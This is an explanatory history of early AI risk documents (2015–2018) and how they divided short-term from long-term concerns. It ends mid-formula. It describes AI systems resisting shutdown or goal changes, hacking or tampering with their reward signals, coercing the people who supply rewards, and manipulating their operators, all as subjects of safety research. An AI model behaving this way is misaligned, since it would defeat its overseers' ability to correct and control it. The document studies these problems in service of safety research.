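# How early AI risk documents separated short-term from long-term concerns, 2015–2018

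## How were AI risks discussed before 2015?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that perceive, learn, reason and make decisions. AI risk means the harm such systems could do through error, through misuse, or because people lose control of them. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers, universities and the US government published a handful of documents that shaped how others talked about these harms. Most of the authors sorted the harms by time horizon, into short-term and long-term concerns. They linked short-term concerns, such as lost jobs or invaded privacy, to AI systems in use or expected soon. They linked long-term concerns to much more capable future AI, to a distant date, or to both.

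By 2014 two discussions of AI risk were under way, with fairly little contact between them. A panel of AI researchers had already tried to sort them into short-term and long-term concerns.

### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

The AI systems of the early 2010s were narrow AI, each built for a single task or domain, such as translation or chess. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) illustrated this limit with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wrote that a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can watch both and learn to do either. General AI, often shortened to AGI,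 would have that kind of breadth and be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

The difference matters for safety because engineers normally check a design against situations they can foresee. The designer of a toaster, for example, thinks about bread and a heating element and makes sure that nothing bad happens when they meet. Deep Blue was already hard to check this way, since its programmers could not foresee its individual moves and knew only that the moves would tend towards winning positions. A general system would act in settings that nobody had listed in advance, so its makers could not check its behaviour in each one and would have to check what it was trying to achieve instead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky called this "a qualitatively different class of problem".

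Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive domain. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then build a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same.

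The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the argument in three premises in *The Singularity* (2010): human-level AI will exist, AI above the human level will follow soon after, and AI far above the human level will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. The argument also assumes that the intelligence of different systems can be compared, and Chalmers accepted that critics might dispute this assumption.

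### Concerns about systems in use

People who worked on existing systems had other concerns. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, gathered many of them in a memo for a new long-running study at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, asked what happens to privacy when software can infer a person's health, beliefs or whereabouts from data. He noted reports that campaigns had used machine learning to sway voters, and asked how automation would change the amount of work available. He pointed out that weapons with some autonomy had existed for decades. He also raised the difficulty of handing control from an automated system back to a person, which had already caused problems in aircraft.

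Horvitz also saw harm in hospitals' slow adoption of machine learning that could improve care. He thought the resulting deaths and costs would probably continue to outweigh the dangers others had raised.

Work on biased software was also well established. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had distinguished bias that comes from social institutions, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that appears only once people use a system. Bostrom and Yudkowsky opened their chapter with a hypothetical case in which a bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications. The bank hides applicants' race from the algorithm, but the approval rate for black applicants falls anyway. An auditor may discover that the algorithm relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods if it is a decision tree, but finding the reason may be nearly impossible if it is a complicated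 neural network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought something like this might already be happening.

The same chapter ends with the possible extinction of humanity, so one work could cover both subjects. Bostrom and Yudkowsky organized most of the chapter by what the machine can do, moving from single-domain algorithms to general AI and then superintelligence, and also discussed whether machines could have moral status. But they did not treat the topics equally, as they thought current AI raised few ethical issues that designers of cars or power plants did not already face.

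### Concerns about machines beyond human control

The other discussion began among mathematicians. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, collected its early statements in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he posted as lukeprog (2012). Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Good wrote in 1959 that an explosion of machine design might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

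Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is more hopeful than its reputation suggests. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers and many others left out this condition when they quoted him, but Gizmodo reprinted the full sentence.

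By 1970 Good was arguing that even if an early ultraintelligent machine was unlikely, its consequences would be so large that people should discuss safeguards at once. He hoped they would have done so thoroughly by 1980. To the suggestion that operators could cut the power, he replied that the machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He therefore wanted its makers to watch its motivation.

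In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that an advanced system could cause harm even with a harmless goal. Whatever its goal, a system could achieve more of it by improving itself, so it has a reason to do so. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because the present goal would then go unmet. For the same reason, it would try to avoid being damaged, switched off or left short of resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced design "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument did not depend on a date and applies whenever a system becomes capable enough.

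If a self-modifying machine tends to keep the goals it starts with, its first designers have lasting influence over it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky made this encouraging point in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that nobody could control intelligence at all. They compared the machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people.

In 2014 Bostrom brought this material to a much wider public with his book *Superintelligence*. He compared humanity's possible position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. The book also popularised the thought experiment of a machine whose goal is to make paper clips. In the version told in *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025), the machine takes resources from every other activity, realises that people will try to stop it, and begins to treat them as a threat.

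Few academics took part in the debate about AI risks before 2015. Chalmers observed in 2010 that most of it had happened on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by Yudkowsky's institute. He suspected that scholars had stayed away because the debate was speculative.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

One group of academics had considered the risks of advanced AI and was mostly unconvinced. In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. It asked them to consider machines that might reach or pass "human-level" abilities and to respond to fears about loss of control, but it gave no dates for these developments.

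The members talked by phone and email for some months and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs liked the parallel but pointed out its limits. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that the biologists had faced urgent developments during a moratorium on research, whereas AI scientists were openly somewhat disappointed with the pace of their field.

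The panel worked in three subgroups. One took up popular fears about the long-term outcomes of AI research, including loss of control. Another dealt with what Horvitz and Selman called "shorter-term challenges", and a third with ethics and law. The subgroups' names varied between sources. AAAI's page has no group with "shorter-term" in its name; the one that remains after matching the other two is "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". In his 2014 memo, Horvitz described a team on the near term, a team on "more speculative long-term outcomes" and a team on legal and ethical challenges. Only two of the three subgroups were therefore divided by time. The ethics and law group took questions about liability, or about machines that choose targets for weapons, whether they were near-term or long-term.

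The shorter-term subgroup wanted more research on protecting privacy, smooth handovers between machines and people, and systems that can explain their reasoning. It also discussed malicious software that would learn about its victims and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of nobody who had built such software yet, but it still counted as a shorter-term concern, apparently because researchers could start work on defences immediately.

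Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But the panel also supported more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better and estimate its likelihood.

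These recommendations are slightly in tension, because if the idea of an intelligence explosion still needed a proper definition, it was early to reassure the public about its likelihood. The support for research is easier to defend, because methods for verifying complex software are useful whether or not an explosion happens.

The report offers little evidence about the danger itself. Horvitz and Selman mentioned the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" without explaining it, and they reported no vote or probabilities. They called the text an interim report, and still described it that way when they reprinted it three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). The report is much better evidence of the mood among prominent researchers in 2009. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, Selman recalled a sense that the field needed careful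 study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside it were too alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

### The 2014 article on control

On 1 May 2014, four scientists warned readers of The Independent about the risks of AI: the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine, to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough.

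In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek described AI's impact over three periods. Their near-term concern was autonomous weapons, which the United Nations and Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to ban. In the medium term, they expected AI to bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. In the long term, they saw no physical law preventing machines from out-thinking people, and they repeated I. J. Good's argument that such machines could improve their own design. They then reduced the three periods to two, writing that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

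The Brookings writer was still quoting the sentence in 2025. It assigns the misuse of power and the loss of power to different periods, but each problem can arise in either period. Horvitz's worry about handovers in aircraft concerned control over machines already in service. And if people did manage to control a superintelligence, they could still misuse it, so it would matter enormously who they were.

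The four authors also complained that little serious research on these questions took place outside a few non-profit institutes. They named four such institutes, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on that centre's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it publicised the article. Their membership does not make the complaint wrong, and Chalmers, who held no such post, had said much the same about academic neglect.

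### Four meanings of "long-term"

Anyone reading the documents that followed should watch the word "long-term", because writers before 2015 had already used it in several ways.

Short-term and long-term concerns can be separated by date, but forecasts of advanced AI varied so much that dates do little to distinguish them. Chalmers collected several forecasts: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers himself would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Vinge made his forecast in 1993, so his earliest date made superhuman machines a short-term prospect, only 12 years away.

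"Long-term" can also describe a level of capability. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues used it this way in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where it meant the risk of an intelligence explosion, whenever that might come. Horvitz's reference to "more speculative" outcomes adds a third meaning, the degree of uncertainty. A speculative concern can also be near-term, as the AAAI panel's concern about malicious software was.

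The last meaning is the time that research takes to pay off. Horvitz and Selman used it when they picked out areas with "valuable payoff in the shorter term". This meaning is the easiest to separate from the others, since research on machines that are still far off can begin today. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested, for instance, that concern about superintelligence already gave researchers a reason to prefer methods based on probability theory to methods that imitate evolution, because the goals of the resulting systems would be easier to predict. That concern is long-term when classified by capability but short-term when classified by research schedule. In January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) presented its agenda as a continuation of efforts like the AAAI panel and used "short-term" and "long-term" as the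 headings of its two main parts.

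## How did the 2015 research priorities document divide its agenda?

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark divided their research agenda by how capable the AI is. The short-term part deals with AI that people already use or expect soon, such as self-driving cars. The long-term part deals with AI that would outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The three researchers wanted work on both to begin immediately.

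### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The agenda accompanied a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark headed, organised the conference. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part. They included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, several economists and lawyers, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. No journalists attended, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission.

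The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) had four main sessions. The sessions on economics and law covered what became short-term topics in the agenda, while those on creating human-level AI and on the intelligence explosion covered long-term topics. No session was mainly about making software reliable, although the law session included how to ensure that autonomous systems do what people want. The agenda used reliability research to connect its two parts, and the authors seem to have made that connection themselves.

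The institute counts the agenda among the conference's three main results, along with an open letter and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. But the authors had apparently started work on it before the conference, since their reference list includes an entry accessed on 27 November 2014. They thanked 17 people by name for comments, including Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel.

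The open letter, also titled *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, is a few paragraphs long. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and pointed to the attached agenda for examples. The letter does not divide research into short-term and long-term. It mentions only "potential pitfalls" and does not use the words "superintelligence" or "risk".

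### A short version and a long one

The agenda has a short version and a much longer one. The short version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, first appeared in January 2015 and appeared again that December, with small changes, in AAAI's *AI Magazine*. The December version kept the two-part structure but added a question about whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, and a new ending in which the authors rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

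The institute produced the long version, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, as a guide for potential grant applicants. It repeats much of the short version word for word but discusses superintelligence far more openly. The short version names the subject only at the end of its last long-term topic, and even there it mostly quotes the AAAI panel and Horvitz's memo for the Stanford study. The survey's writers called general AI and superintelligence "a very real possibility". To suggest how powerful a superintelligence could be, they observed that chimpanzees will survive only if people value their existence more than whatever people could gain by eliminating them.

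The survey also has chapters on forecasting and policy that the short version lacks. The forecasting chapter includes questions about how much warning people would have before general AI arrived and what might lead governments to ban or nationalise the research. The policy chapter covers topics including whether to monitor general AI projects and require security clearances. Applicants therefore received a fuller account of the long-term concerns than readers of the letter and the short agenda.

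### What each part contains

The short-term part of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The economic questions include which jobs machines will take over first, what will happen to wages, and whether a basic income would help. The legal and ethical questions concern privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for accidents. The authors imagined self-driving cars halving the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, and carmakers still facing 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths.

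The computer science research is about robustness, which here means that a system reliably does what people want. The authors split it into four problems:

- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not still behave in unwanted ways.
- **Security** means preventing outsiders from tampering with the system.
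- **Control** means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The long-term part uses the same four headings and applies them to much more capable systems.

| Problem | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a self-driving car's software obeys set constraints | Prove that a system stays safe when it rewrites itself |
| Validity | Stop a cleaning robot from collecting the same dirt repeatedly | Stop a capable agent from taking over its own reward signal |
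| Security | Keep attackers out of a system | Keep a dangerous system inside a secure container |
| Control | Pass the driving safely between car and person | Build a system that does not resist being switched off |

Some short-term work also applies to the long-term part of the agenda. For example, methods that remove bugs from ordinary software would also remove them from the software underneath a general AI. But the long-term part also contains problems that hardly arise with current systems. One concerns an AI system that will rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. If the new version will also rely on proofs, the old version has to establish that those proofs are trustworthy. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency. The old version therefore has no obvious way to prove that a successor using equally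 strong methods will reason reliably. The authors did not know whether this problem could be solved.

The long-term part has no sections on economics or law, and the authors did not explain why. This is odd, because machines that outperformed people at most cognitive tasks would presumably affect wages and ownership far more than self-driving cars would. The survey's policy chapter fills some of the legal gap, but its questions about jobs and income remain in the short-term part. A reader of the short version could easily conclude that very capable AI raises engineering problems and that only present-day AI raises social ones.

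### The line depends on capability

The long-term part opens with some AI researchers' goal of building systems that learn with human-like breadth and "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued, without giving a year or a percentage, that extra research is worthwhile now if there is a "non-negligible probability" of reaching this goal "in the foreseeable future".

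The 2015 research priorities document divided its agenda by what AI systems could do, without setting a date for when the long term begins. A broadly superhuman system would have belonged to the long-term part even if somebody had built it in 2017, and a self-driving car would still belong to the short-term part if it took until 2050 to perfect. According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Leaving out a date meant that the agenda did not depend on such a forecast, which many of its readers would have disputed.

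The 2015 research priorities document mainly uses "long-term" in the sense related to capability, one of four meanings the term already had. It does not use the word for research that pays off slowly or that can wait. The heading "Long-term research priorities" is therefore a little misleading, because it covers research that the authors wanted people to start in 2015.

Capability is a matter of degree, but the document did not specify how broad or capable a system must be to count as a long-term concern, and it defined the short-term part only through examples. A self-driving car or a superintelligence is still easy to classify, but a system that matched people at a third of cognitive tasks would not clearly belong to either part.

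### The home-insurance argument

Many AI researchers doubted that very capable AI was coming, so Russell, Dewey and Tegmark needed an argument for long-term research that did not depend on readers expecting such AI. They began with confident scientific predictions that had failed. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine". The AI Magazine article adds that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

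These two cases are hand-picked, and optimists such as I. J. Good have also been wrong. But errors in both directions are a reason to be uncertain, and the argument holds as long as that uncertainty makes the chance of success more than negligible.

The authors then compared research on robustness to home insurance. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, because a small chance of losing the house justifies a modest payment. Paying more than the expected loss can be sensible, since losing the house would be ruinous.

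Applying the same reasoning to AI takes more steps. In the comparison, the fire corresponds to success in building very capable AI, but success is not in itself a loss. The calculation therefore also needs the chance that success leads to disaster and the share of that danger that research could remove. Let *p* be the chance that very capable AI arrives, *q* the chance that it then causes a disaster if nobody does the research, *r* the proportion of that risk that the research removes, and *L* the size of the loss. On a simple expected-value calculation, the research is worth its cost if

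cost < *p* × *q* × *r* × *L*.

With invented values of 10% each for *p* and *q*, 1 in 1,000 for *r*, and $10 trillion for the loss, the research is worth up to $100 million. If *r* is only 1 in 1,000,000, the research is worth up to $100,000, and a programme costing several million dollars would not be worth funding. The result depends heavily on how much the research would help, which the document did not estimate.

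The document's argument answers the common objection that very capable AI probably won't happen. A low probability is a poor reason to do no research at all, just as it is a poor reason to leave a house uninsured. Someone who puts the chance of very capable AI at 5% can agree with someone who puts it at 90% that a modest research programme is sensible. Members of the AAAI panel who doubted an intelligence explosion could accept this without changing their minds.

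The insurance comparison does not justify large spending or rank long-term research above short-term research. The same money might prevent more harm if spent on making existing systems safer. An insurer must also pay after a fire under its contract, while researchers may find nothing useful. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains one funder's decision to support this research, names that possibility as the grant's most significant risk.

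The insurance argument is weakest on timing, so it cannot settle how to divide effort between near-term and long-term problems. Insurance has to be bought before the fire, but some research on future AI might be better done later, when people know what the systems look like. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, set out this trade-off in a project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Work on long-term problems can still happen in the future, when more people may be available, but work on near-term problems has to happen soon or not at all. However, people tend to be better at answering near-term questions, so a field that starts with those may also need to build up its long-term skills.

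### The vacuum robot and the reward signal

The authors illustrated short-term validity with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. Its designers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dirt container, so its best strategy is to empty the dirt onto the floor, vacuum it up and repeat.

Suppose a cleaning robot scores one point for each gram of dirt it collects, and there are 100 grams on the floor. A robot that cleans once and stops scores 100. A robot that then dumps the dirt and collects it again nine times scores 1,000, but the floor is no cleaner. Engineers could prove that the robot meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. It should reward a clean floor.

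A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still behave badly if φ is false or if ψ does not capture what people want. The vacuum robot is an example of the second problem. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pointed out that no proof can rule out the second problem in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare ψ with.

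The matching long-term problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The authors expected very capable systems to try to manipulate the reward signal or control it directly. They compared this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

Extending the vacuum robot example shows the difference. Suppose the designers correct the specification and reward the robot when a camera shows a clean floor. A simple robot now has to clean the floor to earn the reward. A much more capable one might cover the camera with a picture of a clean floor, or break into the computer that records its score. A better description of the goal may not prevent this, because the robot can interfere with whatever measures its success.

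Both robots are reward hacking, meaning they score well in a way that defeats the designer's intent. The capable one just has more ways to do it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) later included reward hacking as one of its five accident problems.

The short-term and long-term parts of the agenda differ more in the research they suggest than in the faults they describe. For short-term systems, the authors wanted engineers and ethicists to work out what good behaviour means in each setting, perhaps as simplified rules for a self-driving car. They doubted that anyone could write down human preferences for a system that acts across many domains. Even a formal version of a country's laws would work badly, since legislators assume that people will apply laws flexibly. They suggested that such a system might instead learn what people want, for example through inverse reinforcement learning,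 in which a system infers a person's preferences from their behaviour.

### Handing over control and resisting shutdown

The short-term and long-term control problems have less in common. For the short term, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses vehicles and weapons that share tasks with people. A self-driving car might need to return control to its driver, and designers have to decide when it should do so and how to make the change safely. The difficulty is coordinating the car with a driver who may not be ready, since the car has no incentive to keep control.

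In the long term, an AI system may resist people's attempts to change it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited Omohundro's argument that a system has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal. They called for research on corrigible systems, which do not try to stop people from switching them off, repurposing them or changing how they make decisions.

A well-designed handover for cars would not solve this problem, because its designers can assume that the car will not resist. The heading "Control" therefore covers two research problems that both aim to keep people in charge but probably need different methods, which makes this part of the agenda look more continuous than it is.

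### A letter that mainstream researchers could sign

A very wide range of people signed the open letter. The AI Magazine article gives a total of nearly 7,000 signatures, and the institute's annual report gives more than 8,600. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in AI. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and DeepMind's three founders also signed, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk, who had been warning about much more capable AI.

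In 2009, the AAAI panel was mostly sceptical about large-scale loss of control. By 2015, both of its chairs had signed a letter whose attached agenda called for research on the problem of AI systems resisting shutdown. Their support made the long-term concerns more respectable.

The agenda is weaker evidence about what the signatories believed. They endorsed a letter that had no long-term section, and the agenda was attached as a set of examples. A researcher who cared only about bugs in self-driving cars could have signed the letter without reservation. The signatures show broad support for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but not how many signatories worried about superintelligence.

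The agenda's breadth did not satisfy everyone either, and in December the authors still had to answer the charge that they were "anti-AI". They replied that AI was gaining influence over society and that its researchers had a duty to make that influence beneficial, an argument that could support both parts of the agenda.

### The 2015 grants

The letter soon brought in money. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the grants, Musk explained his $10 million donation by pointing to all the leading AI researchers who thought safety was important. The letter was probably not the only reason, as Musk had also spoken in the conference session on the intelligence explosion. CSER (2015), the existential risk centre in Cambridge that Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

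The Future of Life Institute then invited proposals. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) described the aim as supporting the research that the letter had called for. At least one applicant, Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited the agenda's definition of very capable AI almost word for word in a successful proposal on aligning superintelligence with human interests.

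Around 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced 37 awards. Musk's donation provided about $6 million for this first round. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. The institute put the total awarded at $7.1 million, but the individual awards in its annual report add up to only about $6.7 million, and the report does not explain the difference.

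The table below sorts the awards roughly, based on the projects' summaries and titles. The institute itself did not divide them into short-term and long-term. The first two rows correspond to the agenda's long-term part, which includes the discussion of systems that learn human values.

| Subject | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, superintelligence or self-improving AI | 6 | $654,130 |
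| Teaching AI systems human values or judgement | 4 | $639,939 |
| Other research projects | 22 | $3,461,954 |
| A research centre under Bostrom | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 |

The ten projects in the first two rows received about 27% of the money for research projects. Most of the other 22 fit the short-term part better. They included work on legal liability, the economic effects of AI, and deep learning systems that detect when they are likely to be wrong. Heather Roff, whose project concerned human control of weapons, wrote that AI in weapons was "a pressing issue now".

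The research centre is harder to classify as short-term or long-term. The institute described it as a centre for AI policy, a topic that appears only in the short-term part of the short agenda, but Bostrom was best known for writing about superintelligence. If the centre counts as long-term, the long-term share of the combined funding for projects and the centre rises to about 45%.

A funder's motive also cannot be inferred from a project's subject alone. Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in the risks of more advanced AI, yet its example of promising research was Dietterich's project on systems that notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Such a system could ask a person for help, which would be useful in current products and perhaps in much more capable ones. For work like this, the continuity between the agenda's short-term and long-term research let donors with long-term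 concerns fund research that mainstream computer scientists already wanted to do.

Several people who had worked on the agenda also received grants. Russell's project on value alignment won $342,727, the largest award for a single research project. Five people whom the authors had thanked for comments won project grants too, and Dewey helped run the competition. This overlap is not surprising in such a small field, and a review panel recommended the grants. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's final meeting and thought it had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring mainstream academics or established safety researchers.

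The one gap Open Philanthropy saw was that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the grant winners. It suspected that small budgets had led some strong applicants to withdraw. Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, worked on this gap the following year with Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both won grants. Together with three others, they wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which dealt with accidents in machine learning systems.

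## Why did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sort risks by cause instead of by date?

Six machine learning researchers wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to get their colleagues to start experimenting on accident prevention immediately, whatever those colleagues thought about superintelligence. They therefore sorted problems by the mistake behind them, such as giving a system the wrong goal. A designer can make that mistake with an office robot or a far more capable system, so the list didn't need dates or a capability threshold.

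### Accidents without superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, a research laboratory founded a few months earlier, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley.

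"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident by what the designer had in mind. If a robot breaks a vase that its designer wanted intact, that is an accident. If a criminal trains a program to break into websites and it does, that is misuse, because the program works as its maker intended.

Public discussion of accidents had mostly been about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, as in Bostrom's book. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise, though it did not call them false. It cited critics who had made this complaint, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), likewise called most earlier discussion "very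 hypothetical and speculative".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted risks by cause, which let its authors write both for the many readers who had little patience for long-term concerns and for people who worried about more capable AI. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, recalled watching four White House events on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. A paper that opened with superintelligence would probably have put off such readers. But the authors also had ties to people who worried about more capable AI. They thanked Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the 2015 agenda, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

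### Where the design goes wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents into three groups by the point in the design process where things went wrong. In one group, the objective function is wrong, meaning that the formal quantity the system maximises does not match what the designer wanted. Such a system would do harm even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data.

In the second group, the designer knows the right objective, or can ask a person to judge each case, but checking takes too many resources to do often. The system then has to extrapolate from a few examples. In the third group, the objective is right and a system with accurate beliefs would behave well, but harm comes from poor training data, a model that is too simple, or the process of learning itself.

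The authors illustrated all five of their problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Objective too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
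| Trouble in learning | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Trouble in learning | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

The groups overlap, because too little oversight can lead to reward hacking. Suppose a cleaning robot's true objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designer uses a signal that is easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then score well by hiding dirt under a rug. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" noted this link and suggested showing a system its reward on a random 10% of its attempts, to see whether it could learn nearly as fast as one that always saw the reward.

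The two learning problems had more existing research behind them. Engineers can stop a robot helicopter from exploring dangerously with a fixed rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but an agent running a power grid could fail in too many ways to list. For distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones yet often stays highly confident. The goal was to build systems that recognise when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person.

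The difference between this scheme and the 2015 agenda is clearest in the treatment of reward hacking. The 2015 agenda used the same four robustness headings in its short-term and long-term parts. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark separated the vacuum robot from the system that takes over its own reward signal, but Amodei and colleagues treated both as reward hacking.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traced reward hacking to several sources. One is Goodhart's law, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had also cited. A cleaning robot might normally use more bleach the more it cleans, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Another source is that every reward has a physical implementation, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it. The authors considered tampering especially hard to prevent,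 and especially worrying when a person helps supply the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce that person.

### Penalising side effects

The work on side effects shows how a question about very powerful machines can become one that a student can study in a simulator. A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can penalize it for doing so, but cannot list everything in a building that the robot might damage. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore explores a general penalty for changing the environment.

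The simplest version measures how far the present state of the world, *s*ₜ, has moved from the starting state, *s*₀:

score = task reward − *λ* × *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀)

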